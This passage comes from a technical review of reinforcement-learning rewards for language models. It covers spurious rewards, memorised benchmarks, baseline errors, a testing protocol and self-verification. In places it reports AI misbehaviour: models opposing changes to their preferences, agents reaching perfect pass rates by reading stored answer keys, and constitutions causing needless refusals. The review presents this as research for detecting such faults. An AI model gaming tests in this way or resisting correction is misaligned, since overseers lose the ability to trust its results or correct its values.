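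To correct this, Wen, Liu and colleagues first fine-tune the teacher on a mixture of rule-guided answers and ordinary, fuller ones. They report that this improves both safety and helpfulness. *EOPSA* (2026) gives the teacher different instructions for harmful and harmless requests. This targets over-refusal directly, but a person or system must first label each request, which reintroduces external labels.

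### From coherent values to good ones

Wen and colleagues, who developed ICM, argue that pretrained models already have rich representations of concepts such as truthfulness and helpfulness, so training only needs to bring them out. Human labels convey such concepts poorly because annotators make mistakes and disagree, and a preference label shows which answer someone chose but not why. Searching for coherent labels might recover the underlying concept more faithfully than imitating these noisy choices. For widely shared judgements, the results of Alizadeh and colleagues support the claim that pretrained models already represent such concepts. The safety scores of the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant trained on ICM's labels also suggest this.

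The main objection is that a set of values can be coherent and bad. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured both properties. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and presented each pair in both orders. They then fitted a utility to every outcome, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, so that

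$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A good fit means that the choices follow a single ranking. The fit improved as models became more capable, and circular preferences (*x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, but *z* over *x*) fell below 1% in the largest.

Some of the rankings were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to GPT-4o's choices about different numbers of lives and calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to having their preferences changed, which would make bad values harder to correct, though the researchers found no active resistance. Larger models were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion, which is more encouraging.

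Coherence cannot rule out such values, because if every choice were reversed, changing the sign of each $\mu$ would fit the new choices exactly as well. Similarly, ICM's logical rules cannot distinguish a labelling from the same one with every label flipped.

These measurements are limited evidence against coherence training. GPT-4o had already been fine-tuned as an assistant, so its values may come from that stage rather than from pretraining. The models also became more coherent as they became more capable, without being trained for coherence. The study shows that values can be both coherent and objectionable, but not that searching for coherence would produce such values.

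A defender of self-consistent rewards could answer that GPT-4o's values were not coherent enough. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. A search that covered both direct questions and choices between lives would expose the contradiction. But changing either the stated principle or the choices would remove it, so the method would still need a reason to keep the principle. In consistency training, a person settles such conflicts by choosing which answer to trust, but this was tested on sycophancy and harmful requests, not on trade-offs between lives.

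The more practical reply is that people should choose the values and the model should apply them. People write a constitution that names the concept, the model labels cases under it, and people check how the model interprets it. The experiments with value prompts and constitutions show that written instructions can change behaviour without preference labels, but that the change can go too far and cause needless refusals.

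Mazeika and colleagues instead took the chosen values from a simulated assembly of citizens with profiles drawn from US census data. Fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions from 73.2% to 90.6%, and visibly reduced its political slant. So a developer can replace a model's stated preferences with chosen ones. But a language model simulated the citizens, and real people might have voted differently.

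One test of the checking step comes from *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), which asked models to express preferences under Claude's constitution and fitted a reward to them as a weighted sum of scores on named criteria. Although the constitution discourages sycophancy, its weight was positive with Gemma's preferences, near zero with Qwen's, and negative with GPT-OSS's, so the same text had produced different values in different models. Because sycophancy was a named criterion, a developer could see the error and correct it by forbidding a positive weight.

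This method would not detect a fault that nobody thought to put on the list. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* adds that constitutional audits and human review can block a bad result only if they are independent of the policy, the reward model and whatever generates the training tasks.

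## Testing whether a gain is real, and how much outside checking to add

A benchmark score can rise after training even when the reward contains no information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, varying only the reward rule. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Answers that earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
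|---|---|
| Those that matched the answer key | +29.1 points |
| Those that matched the untrained model's majority vote | +27.1 |
| Those that matched a majority vote known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| A random half | +21.4 |
| Any with something in the required answer box | +13.8 |

Majority voting produced a gain of 27 points, but random rewards produced 21.4, so only about six points can be credited to the information in the votes. Even rewards based on the answer key gained only eight points more than random rewards.

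### Why random rewards raised some scores

Part of the gain came from one model family's habit of writing code in its math answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers in words alone. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, this shift would have added about ten points, nearly half of the gain.

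Shao and colleagues also gained 15 points without any training by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." The same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so it helps only a model that is already good at reasoning in code. When the researchers withheld rewards from answers containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers still worked on MATH-500, so code does not explain all the gains.

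Memorised test questions can also explain a gain. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first part of each problem and asked them to continue. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of a MATH-500 question about powers of 2 and then solved it. The table shows how often two models completed a problem word for word from its first 60%, and how often they gave the right answer without seeing the rest.

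| Model and test | Exact completion | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 1.0% |

LiveMathBench appeared after Qwen2.5, so the model could not have memorised it. Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic problems with five or ten steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined performance.

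This is good evidence that random rewards do not teach arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that memorisation explains the whole gain on MATH-500, because the two tasks also differ in other ways. For example, many of the arithmetic answers are long decimals, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorisation inside the network. As training with wrong rewards continued, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave higher probability to the MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text of the problems and answers. Llama and OLMo became worse at predicting both. The researchers could strengthen or weaken the effect by scaling the activity of certain neurons in the middle layers. However, they assumed that a question had leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include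 any question the model had really learned to solve. They found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B, so moving to a newer Qwen model does not avoid the problem.

Neither explanation covers how a random reward can push a model in a consistent direction. Random advantages average zero, but GRPO's clipping rule upsets this balance. With the usual limit of 20%, the rule blocks further increases to a token's probability once it has risen by more than 20% since the model wrote the samples, and further decreases once it has fallen by more than 20%. A token with a starting probability of 0.85 can't rise by 20%, because that would take it to 1.02. Only the limit on decreases can apply, so the token's probability tends to rise. This is a form of sharpening, which favours both memorised answers and established habits.

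In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards mainly to clipping. When they removed it, random rewards no longer gave a consistent gain, and whether performance improved or declined depended on the random seed. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, arguing that clipping makes the policy more deterministic but provides no useful learning signal, and that greater certainty alone does not guarantee better answers. They also report gains from random rewards with Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen-Math cannot explain. The Llama result is more independent evidence, because QwQ comes from Qwen's developer.

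Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO with random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B under one seed and made it worse under another. Two other training algorithms, RLOO and REBEL, left performance unchanged with random rewards. The cause of the gains is therefore still in dispute, but a developer can use random rewards as a control without resolving it.

### Starting scores that were too low

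A gain also looks larger than it is if the untrained model's reported score is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, three of them about confidence rewards. They compared each paper's starting scores with the model developer's official results and with results from the standardised tests in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). Most of the papers substantially understated the untrained model's performance. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when tested properly.

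The causes were ordinary mistakes in some of the evaluations, which used an unsuitable prompt or sampling temperature, cut answers off too early, or failed to recognize correct answers in an unexpected format. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because some official Qwen scores used worked examples in the prompt and the papers' scores did not. But a method that claims to improve reasoning should at least outperform adding a few examples to the prompt, which takes almost no effort.

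Qwen base models are especially sensitive to the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template greatly lowered the models' scores on MATH-500, because they had never trained with it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it had without the template. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes a prompt unrelated to mathematics that improved the same model by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as training on random rewards did.

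A gain can come from better formatting even when the prompt is reasonable, as the early gains in *No Free Lunch* did. A developer can often get the same improvement from a better prompt or a more flexible answer parser. A control run that rewards only the format shows how much of a gain comes from formatting.

### A second model family and a fresh test

Shao and colleagues reran TTRL on ten models. It consistently improved the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not the Llama and OLMo models. The original TTRL paper reported a 15-point gain on MATH-500 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the method can work outside the Qwen family. This disagreement is a reason for developers to test TTRL on the model they plan to use.

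The results also differed on newer questions. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, and rewards based on true answers raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, rewards based on true answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

A test is new only to models trained before its release. LiveMathBench's May 2025 edition was new to Qwen2.5, but it may be in the training data of a model trained in 2026. A program can generate new problems for every evaluation, although random arithmetic tests only a narrow skill. For other subjects, a developer can write new questions or use private ones. The developer can also run the truncated-problem test on any public benchmark before trusting it.

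### When another model grades the benchmark

For open-ended answers, the grader is usually another language model, which may share the training judge's biases, such as a bias toward longer answers. Using a grader from another developer reduces this risk, but measuring the remaining error requires human comparisons.

The software around the grader can fail too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automated loop that rewrote the instructions for a judge of code quality and kept whichever version came closest to reference ratings. One rewrite deleted the rubric. The judge then wrote replies without any ratings, and the evaluation program filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was close to the average reference rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop kept the broken prompt. This loop changed prompts rather than weights, but reinforcement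 learning can exploit the same kind of fault. The evaluation program should therefore count an unreadable judgement as a failure instead of filling in an average score.

### A protocol for testing a gain

1. **Find the untrained model's best score.** Try it with and without the chat template, with a few worked examples, and at the recommended temperature. Use an answer reader that accepts any reasonable format, and give the trained model the same treatment.
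2. **Run the controls.** With the same data, number of steps and settings, train one model on random rewards, one on a format-only reward and, where an answer key exists, one on true answers. If the method produces labels, also train on labels with the same number of random errors, as in the ICM experiments.
3. **Repeat the comparison.** Use at least three random seeds and a second model family.
4. **Test on fresh questions.** Keep them out of training, prompt tuning and the choice of checkpoint.
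5. **Ask people about open-ended answers.** Show them answers from the trained and untrained models in random order, without saying which is which. Compare their choices on the same pairs with the grading model's.
6. **Report an interval around the gain.** Give the result of every seed, including runs that failed.

About 400 human comparisons, not counting ties, are enough for a rough test. If people prefer the trained model in 55% of them, the 95% interval runs from 50.1% to 59.9%, which barely excludes an even split. With 100 comparisons, the interval would run from 45% to 65%. If the win rate on the same 400 pairs is 62% when scored by the grading model, the seven-point difference suggests that the grader is biased towards the trained model, and the human figure is the one to report.

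### The interval around a measured gain

Suppose a model answers 65% of 400 questions correctly before training and 70% afterwards. If the two scores came from separate sets of 400 questions, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{400} + \frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{400}} = 0.033$$

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −1.5 to +11.5 points. A gain of five points on 400 questions could therefore be due to chance.

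Testing both models on the same questions usually gives a narrower interval, because questions that both get right or both get wrong add no noise. If $b$ questions change from wrong to right and $c$ change from right to wrong, out of $n$, the standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

All the rows below have the same five-point gain, from 260 right answers to 280.

| Wrong to right | Right to wrong | 95% interval for the gain |
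|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | +1.9 to +8.1 points |
| 50 | 30 | +0.6 to +9.4 |
| 80 | 60 | −0.8 to +10.8 |
| 98 | 78 | −1.5 to +11.5 |

The last row shows what to expect if the two models' results on each question were unrelated, so its interval matches the one for separate sets. If a paper reports only the two percentages, readers can't tell which row applies. If a fifth of the answers change, as in the second row, a developer needs about 620 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point gain. With separate sets, each model needs about 1,370 questions.

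These intervals account only for the choice of questions, not for how the results might change if the developer trained the model again. Suppose three seeds give gains of 9, 5 and −2 points. The average is 4, but with only three runs the 95% interval is about −10 to +18. Small tests add to the uncertainty. One question on AIME is worth 3.3 points, and *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found that changing the seed can move scores on tests of 30 to 40 questions by ten points or more.

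### Adding a few outside labels

If the controls show that an internal reward adds little, or a run begins to collapse, the developer can add some outside checking to the reward itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which training on a single labelled problem matched training on 7,500, but this doesn't prove that one label is enough. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, training on one labelled problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 26.0 points, less than five points more than random rewards did, and such training often failed on other model families.

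Scarce labels are better used to check the answers that the internal reward favours, because Tan and colleagues found that rewarding wrong answers does more harm than not rewarding right ones. With majority voting, a person or program needs to check only one answer per question, the one that won the vote.

In the eight-sample example, a check would reject the winning answer, 12, and the developer could then set all eight rewards to zero. This would prevent the harmful update, but the model would not learn that the answer is 15 unless someone supplied it.

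If checking every question is impractical, checking a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how often the vote is wrong. Checking only the questions with split votes finds more errors per check but misses those the model gets confidently wrong, so it is sensible to include both kinds of check.

### An experiment with arithmetic puzzles

A model might be able to check its own answers on tasks that are much easier to check than to solve. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 6 and 25 and a target of 49, one solution is 4 × 6 + 25. Four numbers can form up to 7,680 expressions (24 orders × 64 choices of operators × 5 ways to place the brackets), but checking one takes only three calculations.

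The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4,000 puzzles for training and another 1,000 for testing. After the model wrote an expression, a second prompt told it to act as a strict verifier and not look for a new solution. It had to check that the expression was valid, used each number exactly once and reached the target, and then answer True or False. One comparison run used the average log-probability of the answer as its reward, and another used a program that calculated the result.

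One sentence in the paper is ambiguous about whether the model or the program supplied the reward in the self-checking run, but the results show that the reward was the model's own verdict. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200 and later settled above 50%, whereas it would have been 100% throughout if the program had supplied the rewards. The program only measured whether the model's verdict was right. He and colleagues class the method as an external reward because the task is easy to verify, but no outside system checked the answers during training, so in the terms used here it is a judge reward.

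Self-checking led to much higher accuracy than the log-probability reward on both models. The share of correct solutions kept rising even while reward accuracy fell, so the model did not just learn to produce wrong answers that it would approve. A reward accuracy just above 50% is still a concern. A judge that approved every answer would have a reward accuracy equal to the policy's accuracy, so part of the recovery in reward accuracy may have come from better solutions rather than better checking. But the judge must have distinguished some good answers from bad ones, because approving everything would have taught the model nothing.

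The result also depended on the model's ability to follow the checking instructions. The 1.7B base model learned with the detailed prompt but not with a shorter one that listed four checks. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved with both, from just over 60% to more than 80%.

Countdown is a very favourable case for self-checking. The rules are complete, the checking steps fit in a short prompt, and a program can check answers perfectly with almost no compute. A developer with such a program should use it as the reward. The experiment suggests that self-checking can work where verification is easy for the model, but it does not show this for tasks that no program could check. The experiment also did not include majority voting, which would help little here because different correct expressions all reach the same known target.

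### How laboratories combine the two

Some labs use checkable tasks to keep a model's judgement accurate. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, judges its own answers to open-ended requests against written rubrics. Training also updates this judge with results from tasks that have verifiable answers, such as mathematics and code, which is meant to make it more reliable on writing and advice too. This should correct general carelessness in judging, but a correct program provides no evidence about whether the judge has good taste in prose or flatters the user.

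DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, applies self-judgement to mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer does not guarantee valid reasoning. DeepSeek first trained a verifier on proofs that human experts had scored, then used it to reward a model that writes proofs. A further check tests whether the faults the verifier reports are real, which discourages it from inventing them. The proof-writing model is also rewarded for assessing its own work accurately. He and colleagues cite the system in support of self-verification, though they note that its implementation differs from theirs. It differs substantially, because DeepSeek's verifier began with expert labels and the Countdown judge had only a prompt.

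Wahi's 2026 system improves the prompts of agents that review contracts and assess code. A model judge can reject a proposed change but cannot overrule a mechanical check. One model diagnoses failures and another drafts a correction, but neither can apply it. The system keeps a change only if the pass rate on the training cases does not fall, and it raises a warning if that rate improves while the rate on a frozen test set does not. This arrangement would also suit weight training. Wahi found that rewriting the judge's rubric soon stopped helping and that only requiring the judge's output to follow a fixed order gave a reliable gain. The test suites had between 9 and 100 cases, so they give better evidence that these failures occur than of how often they occur.

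### What each check can miss

He and colleagues argue that outside checks are the more promising basis for long training runs, because a compiler or proof checker does not become less reliable as the model improves. The checker itself does stay reliable, but a stronger model may find more ways around it. In one production system Wahi describes, agents reached a 100% pass rate by reading stored answer keys, when their true rate was 68%. Wahi later added test cases that agents could pass only by cheating, so that a perfect score would reveal it.

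| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | A wrong final answer | Bad reasoning, memorised answers and mistakes in the key |
| Program run against tests | Code that fails a test | Faults outside the tests, and code written only to pass them |
| Formal proof checker, such as Lean | An invalid step | A formal statement that differs from the intended problem |
| Numerical test of a formula | A wrong value at the tested points | Errors at other points |
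| Prediction of human-written text | A mismatch with what the writer wrote | False or harmful statements in the text |
| The model's own verdict | Slips that are easy to spot on a second look | Misconceptions that also affected the answer |
| Human comparison | Answers that people dislike | Errors that people cannot see, and persuasive falsehoods |

Many tasks that matter for alignment have no mechanical check for the quality the developer wants. No program can decide whether advice to a grieving person was kind, whether a borderline request deserved a refusal, or how to weigh liberty against safety. The outcome of a long-term plan may serve as a check, but it arrives too late to guide training.

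A program can still check parts of these tasks, such as whether a cited source exists, a quotation is accurate, or a budget adds up. These checks are worth adding as requirements that an answer must meet before the judge scores it. If they earn extra reward instead, the policy may add citations and sums that nobody needs. For the rest, the only outside check is a sample of human judgements. Where informed people disagree, the developer should record the disagreement instead of forcing a single label.
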